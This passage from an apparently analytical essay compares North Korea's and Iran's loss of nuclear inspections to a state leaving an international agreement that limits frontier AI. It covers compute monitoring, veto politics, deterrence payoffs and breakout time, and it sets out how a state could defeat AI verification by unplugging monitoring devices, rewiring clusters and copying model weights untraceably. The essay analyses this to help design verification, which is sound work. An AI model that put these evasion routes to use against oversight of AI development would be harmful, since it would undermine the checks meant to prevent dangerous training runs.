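The reactor was the easiest thing to monitor. Its steam was visible from space, and its size limited it to roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, by Hecker's figures. Outsiders could therefore estimate the most new plutonium North Korea could have made.

Outsiders could set no such upper limit on enrichment. On 12 November 2010 Hecker returned to Yongbyon and looked down from an observation deck on what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges. He had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it was a workshop for fuel rods (Hecker 2010, *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*). On all six of his earlier trips, North Korean officials had denied having any enrichment programme.

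Hecker's North Korean hosts told him that construction had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled a later group of inspectors. The plant had gone undetected in the middle of one of the most closely photographed sites in the world. Hecker estimated that, if reconfigured, it could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. He worried most that a similar plant, set up to make bomb material, might exist elsewhere.

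Satellite analysts still face the same limits. *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2021), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, reported that the steam plant serving the reprocessing building had been running for months. 38 North's analysts judged that this fitted a reprocessing campaign but could not confirm one without more visual evidence or someone on the ground. The website's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) supported the IAEA's view that a new building at the site was probably for enrichment. Much of the evidence was the building's resemblance to another suspected enrichment plant, at Kangson.

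This history only partly supports the second proposed lesson, that monitoring ends before the dangerous work begins. The lesson holds for the fuel rods, and apparently for the enrichment hall of 2009. But the enrichment programme had begun out of inspectors' reach while they were still living at Yongbyon, so they were not monitoring it in the first place.

### Why a gap in the accounts is hard to close

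"Continuity of knowledge" is the IAEA's term for an unbroken chain of evidence about nuclear material. An inspector measures a batch once, seals the container and points a camera at it. As long as the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, the next inspector can rely on the old measurement. If somebody breaks the seal, inspectors can no longer assume the measurement is current. When they return, they can measure the material that is there, but they cannot easily show that there was never any other material.

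If North Korea had invited inspectors back in 2004, handed over 25 kilograms of plutonium and sworn that this was everything, its declaration would have matched the low end of Albright's range. North Korea could still have been hiding another 5 kilograms, enough for about one bomb.

Inspectors would have analysed the reprocessing waste to narrow the range. North Korea told Hecker that it had mixed the new waste with waste from its declared reprocessing in 1990. If that is true, the mixing also damaged the evidence in the older dispute about undeclared plutonium.

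Restoring lost knowledge of a nuclear programme takes years, even when the state cooperates. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to verify North Korea's first declaration, which covered a small programme with one working power reactor. The two sides held 17 rounds of technical talks without settling any key issue, and North Korea never agreed to discuss the plan for the verification work.

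### Iran lost its inspectors and stayed

Inspectors lost access in Iran even though it had not withdrawn from the treaty. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told its members on 13 November 2026 that it still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

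Nobody outside Iran can now verify where the country's uranium enriched to 60% is. Iran had about 440 kilograms of it before the strikes, and 60% is close to the 90% that a bomb needs. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, so the stockpile amounted to about ten significant quantities.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. The only site in Iran that inspectors have visited recently is the Bushehr power station, in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In its November report, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". It used nearly the same words about North Korea in 2002. Neither statement is a finding that anyone has moved nuclear material.

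Iran and Western governments disagree about who is responsible for the break in inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that at the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". A year earlier, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), the three European governments had argued that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

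Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also argued that the United States, which sits on the Board, could obtain inspection data and use it to plan further attacks. Iran cited an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

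Both positions have some merit. The bombing created the gap and explains why Iran would hesitate to tell anyone where its uranium is, but not why inspectors still cannot count the material 17 months later. Outsiders would see the same lack of access if Iran were enriching the uranium further.

Iran had not left the NPT as of November 2026, but its parliament was discussing withdrawal, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reports that one senior legislator supported leaving.

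Arguably, a state in Iran's position should leave the treaty only once it has a weapon. If it gave notice earlier, it would reveal its intentions to governments that had already bombed it, and it would have nothing new to deter them with. Staying in the treaty restricts it comparatively little when inspectors are already shut out. North Korea gave notice before it had finished a weapon, but it had another deterrent because its artillery could reach Seoul.

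The two cases suggest that withdrawal from a treaty and the loss of monitoring are separate events. After monitoring ends, a country may leave the treaty within weeks or not at all. In both countries, the end of monitoring stopped other governments from knowing where the material was.

### Which AI monitoring would survive an exit?

Some ways of monitoring AI development need the departing state's consent, and its government could end them in a day. Others work from outside its borders, or through people it does not fully control.

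| Method | Does it need consent? | What it can show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Yes | How many chips are present, and of what type | Sites they cannot enter |
| Auditors embedded in AI companies | Yes | Code, training logs and test results | Work their hosts keep from them |
| Monitoring devices in data centres | Yes | Whether chips are training a model, and for how long | Undeclared chips |
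| Satellite images | No | New buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | What the chips are computing |
| Power use | Partly | The rough size of a large site | Small runs, and the purpose of large ones |
| Chip sales records | Not if the makers are abroad | How many chips the state has bought | Smuggled and home-made chips |
| Intelligence | No | Plans, orders, hidden sites | Whatever the state protects best |
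| Whistleblowers | No, but they take the risk | Intentions, methods, secret projects | Anything they were not told |

Only the methods that need consent observe the computing directly. For example, a device on the cables between chips can measure how much data the chips exchange, and a large training run produces heavy, regular traffic, which answering users' questions usually does not. An auditor can compare a company's logs with the model it has released. If the departing state unplugs the device and sends the auditor home, no method in the lower half of the table replaces them.

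Once inspectors are gone, outsiders have mostly evidence about buildings and hardware. Cooling equipment is visible from above, and its size limits how much power a site can use and therefore roughly how many chips it can run. Sales records also show how many chips the state owned when it left the agreement.

The usefulness of suppliers' sales records depends on which country leaves. If China left, American and Taiwanese firms could still report what they had sold to it, but not what Chinese factories were making. If the United States left, the remaining members would lose access to Nvidia's records.

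Outsiders could use such evidence to make a calculation like Hecker's for the reactor, estimating the most training possible from the number of chips and the time available. That maximum would be far too high to reassure anyone. An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so a 100-megawatt data centre could hold about 70,000 of them. Running at half their peak rate for a year, those chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, some 2,000 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

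Outsiders also wouldn't notice a run that barely exceeded the limit. A thousand H100s could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days while drawing 1.4 megawatts, less than 2% of that site's load.

After exit, chips in known locations are a bigger problem than hidden ones. Analysts might know the address of every large data centre in the departing state and still be unable to tell a forbidden training run from a translation service. Steam at Yongbyon was evidence of a restart because the reactor had been shut down for eight years. But a commercial data centre runs all the time, and its cooling plant looks much the same whatever the chips are doing.

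An agreement that required surplus chips to be switched off would make remote monitoring more useful, because heat from a site that was supposed to be idle would be evidence that chips were running there. Outsiders would lose that evidence under an agreement that kept all the chips busy on permitted work, because the sites would give off heat anyway.

Better algorithms, which lower the compute needed for a dangerous model, are even harder to observe because satellites can't detect them. The remaining parties could follow the departing state's published research until it stopped publishing. After that, they would depend on spies and whistleblowers.

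Exit would also change the position of whistleblowers. An engineer who reports a secret training run while the state is a party exposes a breach of an international promise, but after the state leaves, the same engineer may only be giving away state secrets, because there may be no breach to report.

Copying a model's weights leaves almost no trace. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a drive the size of a pack of cards. Before an exit, auditors could check that a company had stored its weights securely. After an exit, nobody could show how many copies existed. A stolen copy would also leave the original in place, whereas removing the fuel rods left their pool empty.

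### Treating interference as a violation

The seals at Yongbyon worked as intended, since the IAEA knew within a day that North Korea had broken them. By North Korea's account, it started reprocessing in mid-January. Governments that acted on 22 December would have had about three weeks before then, while those that waited for the withdrawal announcement would have had a few days.

This suggests that an AI agreement should count interference with monitoring as a violation that triggers a response, without waiting for a withdrawal notice. Iran's example strengthens the case for this, because a rule tied to withdrawal would never have applied there.

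An AI agreement would have to do more than call such interference a violation. North Korea's interference was already a violation, as ElBaradei had warned on 12 December. In its resolution of 6 January, the Board threatened to find North Korea in "further non-compliance", although the country had been in non-compliance since 1993. The safeguards system had no consequence that followed from the finding. Drafters of an AI agreement would have to specify one, set a deadline and decide who triggers it. Deciding who triggers it would itself be difficult.

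They should also settle which agreement each device belongs to. The same cameras served both the Agreed Framework and the safeguards agreement, and North Korea exploited this overlap. A deal between the United States and China alongside a wider treaty could create the same problem.

The main objection is that equipment breaks. If an agreement monitored 500 data centres with 20 devices in each, and every device developed a fault resembling tampering once in five years, inspectors would receive about 2,000 alarms a year, nearly all of them false. The agreement would quickly collapse if each alarm triggered sanctions.

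A better rule would be to look for several devices failing together. If faults are independent, then across the whole system, two devices at the same site would fail on the same day about ten times a year, but three would do so only about once in thirty years. North Korea disabled everything at several buildings within four days, which no one could have mistaken for a fault.

Assuming that equipment failures are independent is optimistic, however, because a power cut can disable a whole site and a bad software update can disable every site. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. A similar failure in treaty equipment during a political crisis could look like a coordinated breakout.

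A state's response to a fault is more informative than the fault itself. The IAEA asked North Korea to let inspectors put new seals on immediately, and North Korea ignored the request. A government with nothing to hide can let a technician in to fix a broken camera. The trigger could therefore be a state's refusal to allow a repair within a fixed time after the signal is lost.

The time allowed would have to be very short, or the chips would have to stop in the meantime. In a two-day outage, the 70,000 H100s in the earlier example could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, twelve times the MIRI draft's limit. A government could also arrange a series of short outages, each with a plausible excuse. A safer rule would require a site to shut down its chips whenever its monitoring fails and restart them only after inspectors have repaired the monitoring. Outsiders could partly check compliance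 by looking for heat from the site.

Iran's objection would still apply, because a rule that punishes refusal would punish a government that kept inspectors out for fear that their data would guide an attack. The MIRI draft makes that fear reasonable, since it would collect the location of every large cluster and permit military strikes as a last resort. An inspectorate could keep precise locations to itself and give governments only totals, but those governments would then find it harder to check its work. Even then, some states would refuse access for fear of being bombed, and outsiders would struggle to tell them from states hiding a training run.

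## Who can respond when the departing state or its ally holds a veto?

When North Korea cut the IAEA's seals in December 2002, the agency could report the breach but could not punish it. That power belongs to the United Nations Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter in response to anything it judges a threat to international peace. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) votes against it.

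### Thirty years of decisions on North Korea

| Date | Proposal | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May 1993 | Resolution 825, asking North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and admit inspectors | 13 for, 2 abstentions | Adopted |
| 9 April 2003 | A statement condemning the withdrawal | No vote | No statement |
| 15 July 2006 | Resolution 1695, restricting missile-related trade after missile launches | 15 for | Adopted |
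| 14 October 2006 | Resolution 1718, sanctions after the first nuclear test | 15 for | Adopted |
| 26 May 2022 | Tighter sanctions after new missile tests | 13 for, 2 against | Chinese and Russian vetoes |
| 28 March 2024 | Another year for the panel monitoring the sanctions | 13 for, 1 against, 1 abstention | Russian veto |

In 1993 China weakened the Security Council's response without blocking it. Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal* reports that the other four permanent members and most of the elected members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and not make nuclear weapons. Because China objected, Resolution 825 only called on North Korea to cooperate and did not mention sanctions. China and Pakistan still abstained. Their companion article, *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (2005), adds that China would not promise Washington that it would refrain from vetoing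 a tougher text, apparently because it wanted the Americans to negotiate.

The Council did even less in 2003. The IAEA referred the case to it in February, and the United States, with French and British support, wanted the five permanent members to draft a condemnation. On 13 March China's ambassador said that China was blocking their meeting and wanted the United States to talk to North Korea instead, according to Dawn's *China opposes UN meeting on North Korea* (2003). Russia also objected to the Council's involvement, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT* records.

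The full Council finally met behind closed doors on 9 April, a day before the withdrawal took effect, counting three months from the announcement. China and Russia opposed a condemnation because they feared it would escalate the crisis, RFE/RL (2003) reported. The Council's president told journalists only that members had "expressed their concern".

### A veto cast and a veto expected

No permanent member cast a veto in 2003, because nobody put a resolution to a vote. A formal Council statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members, so China could block one by withholding its agreement, and PBS (2003) reported that China had said beforehand it would. China would probably have vetoed a resolution imposing sanctions, judging by its resistance to a much milder text.

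It is also unclear how much more the United States wanted. Its ambassador, John Negroponte, said after the meeting that Washington was satisfied with the outcome and wanted a diplomatic solution, according to VOA's *Security Council Fails to Agree on Statement Condemning N. Korea's Nuclear Program* (2003). American troops had invaded Iraq three weeks earlier. Ford, a US assistant secretary of state until 2021, credits China in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* with preventing any Council action until the 2006 test. This probably gives China too much of the responsibility. China's opposition explains why there was no condemnation, but nobody knows whether nine members would have voted for sanctions.

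The effect of an expected veto is hard to study because governments seldom propose measures they expect to be vetoed, so the record contains few of the measures that the veto prevented.

North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006 changed China's position. Three years earlier, China had refused to join in a critical statement. Five days after the test, it and the other fourteen Security Council members voted for Resolution 1718, which imposed economic sanctions. The Council tightened the sanctions several times up to 2017. According to DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022), the Council did not split over punishing North Korea until China and Russia vetoed new sanctions in May 2022.

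A sufficiently alarming event can therefore end an ally's protection. A nuclear test is easy to recognise because seismometers around the world register it, but an AI breakout might produce no comparable signal before the system is in use.

The later vetoes show that allies can resume protecting a departing state. China and Russia vetoed the 2022 draft, calling it counterproductive and inhumane, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime*. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022) explains that their vetoes required the General Assembly to hold a debate within ten working days, under a rule it had adopted a month earlier. A debate may embarrass a government that uses its veto, but the Assembly cannot order sanctions.

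In 2024, Russia's veto ended the eight-expert panel that had investigated sanctions evasion since 2009. The Security Council had renewed the panel's mandate unanimously for 14 years. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records two explanations for the veto. Russia's representative said the sanctions had failed and the panel had become a Western weapon. The American representative said the panel had begun to report Russia's own breaches, and several Council members accused Russia of buying North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine. South Korea's representative compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". The American explanation is more convincing because Russia had accepted the panel until it needed the munitions.

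The sanctions remained in force because repealing them would take a vote that the United States could veto. The panel ended because its mandate had an expiry date, and renewing it required a vote that could also be vetoed. Since a veto protects whatever continues by default, the drafters of an AI agreement could give the inspectorate a permanent mandate that only a vote can end, so that no single government could shut it down by blocking a renewal.

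### What Resolution 1718 is a precedent for

Under the MIRI draft, a state that has left can still face action over dangerous AI work. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent Resolution 1718, in which the UN Security Council sanctioned North Korea after it had withdrawn from the NPT.

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 in response to a North Korean nuclear explosion. It acted under its general powers, and the UN Charter binds North Korea whether or not it belongs to the NPT. In 1998 the Council had condemned nuclear tests by India and Pakistan, which had never joined the treaty. Resolution 1718 did order North Korea to follow the rules that apply to NPT parties, but this was a new order, which any permanent member could have vetoed. The resolution therefore does not show that the treaty's own duties outlived North Korea's exit.

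The Security Council's response to North Korea does not support the use of force either. The Council acted under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and other non-military measures. By contrast, the MIRI draft would let individual states bomb a data centre without asking the Council.

Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the UN Security Council need not wait for a nuclear explosion before it acts. The NPT's negotiators took most of the exit clause from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but they added a requirement that a departing state notify the Security Council and give its reasons. Brazil complained during the negotiations that this would restrict the right to leave. The Soviet delegate agreed, but said the Council's responsibility for international peace justified the restriction. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Council could delay a withdrawal, attach conditions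 to it or forbid it.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left the treaty, considers it impossible to deny states the right to withdraw (*Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*, 2020). The disagreement over that right has limited practical effect, because the UN Security Council can forbid a state to build weapons without deciding whether it is still in the treaty, and it has to vote in either case.

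### Two AI powers, each with a veto

North Korea needed an ally with a veto in the UN Security Council, whereas the United States and China, the leading AI powers, each have their own. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. Either country could therefore veto these measures if it left an AI agreement.

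The MIRI draft's Executive Council, which decides by consensus, has much the same problem. The United States and China, its only initial members, would both have to agree before it could inspect a suspected site, find a violation, call for sanctions or amend the agreement. If the United States suspected that China was hiding a data centre, China could block the inspection.

Scher and colleagues modelled these challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the governing council vote against it within 12 hours, whereas the MIRI draft requires every member of the Executive Council to approve it. A government must then open the site within 24 hours, but the deadline has no effect if that government can block the inspection.

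The draft gives the United States and China each a veto because neither would be likely to join an agreement under which other states could outvote it on its own security. It also lets each country run its own verification and requires the technical body to give both everything it collects. China could keep inspectors out of one building, but it could not stop the United States from studying the rest of the evidence. Still, the two countries could fix the worst of the problem, and give up fairly little sovereignty, by keeping unanimity for amendments and adopting the Chemical Weapons Convention's default for inspections.

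### Leaving as a third state, or as one of the two powers

North Korea is a fair model for what would happen if a state other than the United States or China left an AI agreement. The outcome would depend largely on whether Washington or Beijing chose to protect that state. Ford argues that Russia and China tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. Both voted for sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, which counts against a strong version of this claim. But a government might well tolerate a friendly state's AI breakout if it expected to share the results. It would have much less reason to do so if it believed, as MIRI does, that superintelligence would kill everyone.

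Few countries could make their own advanced AI chips, so suppliers could put more pressure on most third states than they could on North Korea. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that North Korea probably mined its own uranium and copied its reactor from a published British design, so foreign governments had little to withhold.

If the United States or China left an AI agreement, two American treaty exits would be closer models than North Korea's. One was from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from attacks by terrorists or rogue states (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The treaty's exit clause did not involve the Security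 Council, and Bunn and Rhinelander consider the American withdrawal lawful.

Nobody imposed sanctions. Russia called the decision a mistake. When the exit took effect in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have reduced long-range nuclear weapons but had never entered into force.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States left in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched missile of a type the treaty had banned. Russia had offered not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did, but dropped this restraint in 2025. In North Korea's case, the departing state was itself the violator.

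The other party did not punish the United States in either case. It regained its own freedom to build, and eventually used it. Finke expects something similar in AI. He assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless countries had some technical means of stopping each other's chips. The American exits suggest that reputation is a weak restraint. In May 2002, after the United States had announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, Russia signed a new treaty with it on reducing nuclear warheads.

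These examples may understate how a rival would react to an AI exit. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, Russia could safely be patient because it had thousands of warheads, far more than any American defence could stop. A government that expected an AI breakout to leave it permanently inferior would need to act quickly.

### The threat to start again

The other power's ability to resume development may therefore deter an exit more than any sanction. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, analyses this threat with a simple game between two countries that have agreed to pause. Before the cost of monitoring, each country's payoffs are:

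| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances and the other never responds | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps the pause while the other advances | 0.6 |

The values combine survival, control over the technology and the cost of development. Gan assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both sides pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. The numbers are illustrative, and no evidence establishes them.

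A country that discovers a rival's secret project in time can keep waiting, which is worth 0.6, or restart its own development, which is worth 1.0. It would restart, so its threat to do so is credible. A country considering cheating therefore expects 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, so cheating becomes unattractive once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%.

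An open exit is simpler because the rival knows about it at once. If the rival restarts, the departing state's payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.0. Sanctions would have to be very severe to reduce its payoff as much, and the rival can restart without anyone else's vote.

On these numbers, a government would leave only if it judged the race differently. Gan assumes that a race would split control over AI evenly. If a government instead expects to win 90% of that control, the race is worth 1.96 to it, still less than the 2.5 from staying in the agreement. If it also puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 20% instead of 40%, the race is worth 2.88, and it should leave. In this example, neither belief alone is enough to make it leave.

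However, the threat works only if the country making it would rather race than lose. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, that country would do better to restart than to wait and hope only if it put the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race below about 53%. If it thought one country's project was as dangerous as two, the limit would be 70%. A government that fully accepted MIRI's view of superintelligence would have the strongest reason to sign an agreement, but it could not credibly threaten to build superintelligence if another country left.

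The threat also requires the waiting country to keep enough chips and engineers to resume, and to resume before its rival has won.

Carrying out a threat to resume development ends the agreement. Governments that impose sanctions can keep their own promises in the meantime and lift the sanctions when the state returns to compliance, but a country that resumes development is doing what the agreement exists to prevent. Once both have resumed, each is back in the race at 1.0, the same as without an agreement. Under the explicit terms of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, one party's notice ended the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in 1934. If the two AI powers went back to racing, every other member would bear the danger without having had a say.

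### Responses that need no new vote

Goldschmidt proposes settling the response before any state leaves. As Ford describes the proposal, the Security Council would adopt a binding resolution that named no country. It would declare any notice of withdrawal from the NPT a threat to international peace, give inspectors wider powers in states that had broken their safeguards obligations, and keep safeguards on sensitive facilities after an exit. An alternative version would apply the declaration only to states the IAEA had already found in violation.

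Governments may accept such a rule more easily while they do not know whom it will affect. In 2003 China was considering the fate of a neighbour, and it might have found a general rule less threatening. The resolution would settle in advance that a withdrawal was a threat, but the Council would still have to decide on specific penalties later, and a permanent member could veto them.

Getting the resolution adopted would also be difficult. Many non-aligned states consider the NPT unfair because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and they object to anything that would make leaving harder. Ford wants to deter almost every withdrawal but concedes that some could be justified. If American guarantees collapsed and Poland or South Korea faced invasion, he would not tell that country to give up its existence for the sake of non-proliferation. In 2009 the Council adopted Resolution 1887,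 which encouraged suppliers to reclaim nuclear items from a state that left, but by Ford's account it was not binding.

In an AI agreement, the United States and China would have to either approve a rule that covered their own exits or exempt themselves. They would probably refuse to be covered, and an exemption would recreate the NPT's two classes of state and the resentment that division causes.

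A resolution can go further and make the penalty automatic. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came with such a mechanism, known as snapback. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return because it required no vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China declared the process invalid. An automatic penalty can legally get around a veto, but a great power that opposes the penalty may still refuse to enforce it.

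Countries could also write automatic penalties into their own laws. Ford recommends mandatory national sanctions against any state that leaves the NPT after breaking it, and would let national authorities decide whether a breach has occurred. Passing the law in advance makes the threat more believable, since leaders do not have to find the will to act during a crisis.

A country that writes automatic sanctions into its law can later amend that law. American law imposed automatic sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998. Congress let the president waive many of them later that year, and George W. Bush lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when the United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Automatic penalties make it more likely that a state is penalized at first, but they do not guarantee that the penalties will last.

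A coalition can impose sanctions without Security Council approval or a prior law. After Russia ended the expert panel, the United States said it would find another way to monitor the sanctions on North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. In October 2024, eleven countries set up their own monitoring team, which can publish its findings but lacks the authority of a UN body.

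A coalition would have more leverage in AI than it has over North Korea, because the chip supply chain is narrow. Cutting off new chips might be the best first response against a third state, but it would take time to work because the state would keep the chips it already has.

The same sanctions would do much less against either great power. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it cannot threaten to start. To turn the restrictions into a penalty for leaving, it would have to relax them when China joined the agreement and promise to restore them if China left. A coalition sanctioning the United States would lack the country that designs most of the chips. Taiwan could stop manufacturing the chips and the Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines, but both rely on American military protection.

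### Protective actions

The MIRI draft permits cyber and military action as a last resort, and no veto can block it. Any party with credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence, or is about to, may take these "protective actions", which can also include seizing chips. Outside emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council should come first. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not use the operation to seize territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

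The argument for letting states respond without a committee's approval is that if anyone builds the prohibited AI, the result could be irreversible. Scher and colleagues put the threat in writing because they think clear consequences deter better than vague ones. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as evidence that governments already act this way.

However, the draft lets either the United States or China bomb a suspicious data centre without consulting the other, while an inspection requires both to agree. A government whose request for an inspection had failed could therefore attack and cite the refusal as part of its evidence. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but it also needs consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

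The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about when a state may strike first, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The parties could consent to the use of force against one another, but a state that had left could argue that its consent had ended.

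*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that leaders may be unwilling to commit to military action, which would leave violators undeterred, though it argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the restraint on others. That is plausible when the target is weak. But in 1994 the United States was preparing to attack Yongbyon when it turned to negotiation, even though North Korea did not yet have a usable nuclear weapon.

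The reply is much less persuasive between the United States and China. To order an attack, leaders would have to fear the other side's data centre more than nuclear war and be confident that the evidence was right. The attack might also fail, because a copy of the model's weights could survive elsewhere. The target's leaders would see missiles or aircraft approaching and could not be sure that data centres were the only targets. If they feared for their nuclear forces or command systems, they might use their nuclear weapons before losing them.

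Cyber sabotage carries less risk of this. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and did not immediately know what was breaking its machines. If a nuclear-armed government found such an attack in its data centres days after announcing its withdrawal from the agreement, it would have to guess whether the sabotage was preparation for a larger attack.

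## How quickly could a state build a prohibited AI system after leaving?

Other governments would need time to organise sanctions or sabotage, or to restart their own AI development. How much time they would have depends on how far the departing state still is from the system it wants. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test 45 months after announcing its withdrawal, but that interval is a poor guide even for nuclear weapons.

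### What the 45 months measured

| Date | Event | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal | None |
| Mid-January 2003 | Reprocessing begins, by North Korea's account | Days |
| Around the end of February 2003 | The plant has separated enough plutonium for one bomb (estimate) | About 7 weeks |
| End of June 2003 | Reprocessing ends, by North Korea's account | 5½ months |
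| 8 January 2004 | Hecker sees what his hosts say is plutonium metal | 12 months |
| 10 February 2005 | North Korea declares that it has made nuclear weapons | 25 months |
| 9 October 2006 | First nuclear test | 45 months |

The estimate for February 2003 assumes that the fuel rods yielded 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium and that the plant processed them at a steady rate. At that rate, the plant would have separated 8 kilograms, the IAEA's "significant quantity", in five to eight weeks. The IAEA estimates that turning spent fuel into the metal parts of a bomb takes one to three months. North Korea could therefore have had a weapon by about April 2003 if its other components were ready, but nobody outside the country knows whether they were.

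Measuring warning time by the date of the first test overstates it, because a state can have a bomb without testing it. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design, and South Africa built six bombs without ever conducting a nuclear test. North Korea also chose when to test, and did so when talks with the United States and four other countries had stalled.

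North Korea's engineers may have needed the years between the 2003 withdrawal announcement and the 2006 test to build a working bomb. The 2006 explosion was smaller than one kiloton, although North Korea had reportedly told China to expect four, and a bomb assembled in 2003 might have failed. Outsiders can say only that North Korea's breakout time after the announcement was between a few months and 45 months.

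The 45 months also don't include the work North Korea did before leaving. When it left, it already had a reactor, a reprocessing plant and a pool full of spent fuel.

A state might complete a prohibited AI system without any test that outsiders could detect. If outsiders dated its completion to the day they first saw the system in use, they would overestimate their warning time, as people do when they date North Korea's first bomb to its 2006 nuclear test.

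### What a departing state would still have to do

Building a frontier model requires chips, data centres to house and power them, research into what to train and how, and a training run. How much of this a state would still need after leaving depends on what the agreement let it keep.

| Part of the work | A state with no AI industry | A state that keeps its lawful chips and weights |
|---|---|---|
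| Obtaining chips | Years, if suppliers refuse to sell | Finished |
| Building or converting data centres | Months or years | Mostly finished |
| Training | Hours to years, depending on the chips and the target | The same, or less if engineers start from existing weights |
| Research | Years of hiring and experiments | Finished for models it already knows how to build |

A state that lawfully held chips and model weights would be about as far along as North Korea was in January 2003, or further. North Korea already had the nuclear material and an intact plant to process it.

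The state would still have to convert its data centres from running AI systems to training them. Chips that answer users' questions can run in small independent groups, but a large training run needs fast connections among thousands of chips. The state might have to rewire its data centres, and would have to remove or bypass any monitoring equipment. It could buy the cables and write the software before it gave notice of withdrawal, and inspectors might have no reason to object to either.

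Electricity would be less of an obstacle to expanding computing capacity than it seems, at least if the departing state were the United States. Epoch AI calculated that the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generators planned there for 2027 could supply a 7.4-gigawatt training cluster. A cluster that size would run about five million H100 chips. The government could speed up the equipment orders through the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its needs ahead of other customers'. It would still have to find the chips, so the stock it holds when it leaves matters a great deal.

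### How long the training run would take

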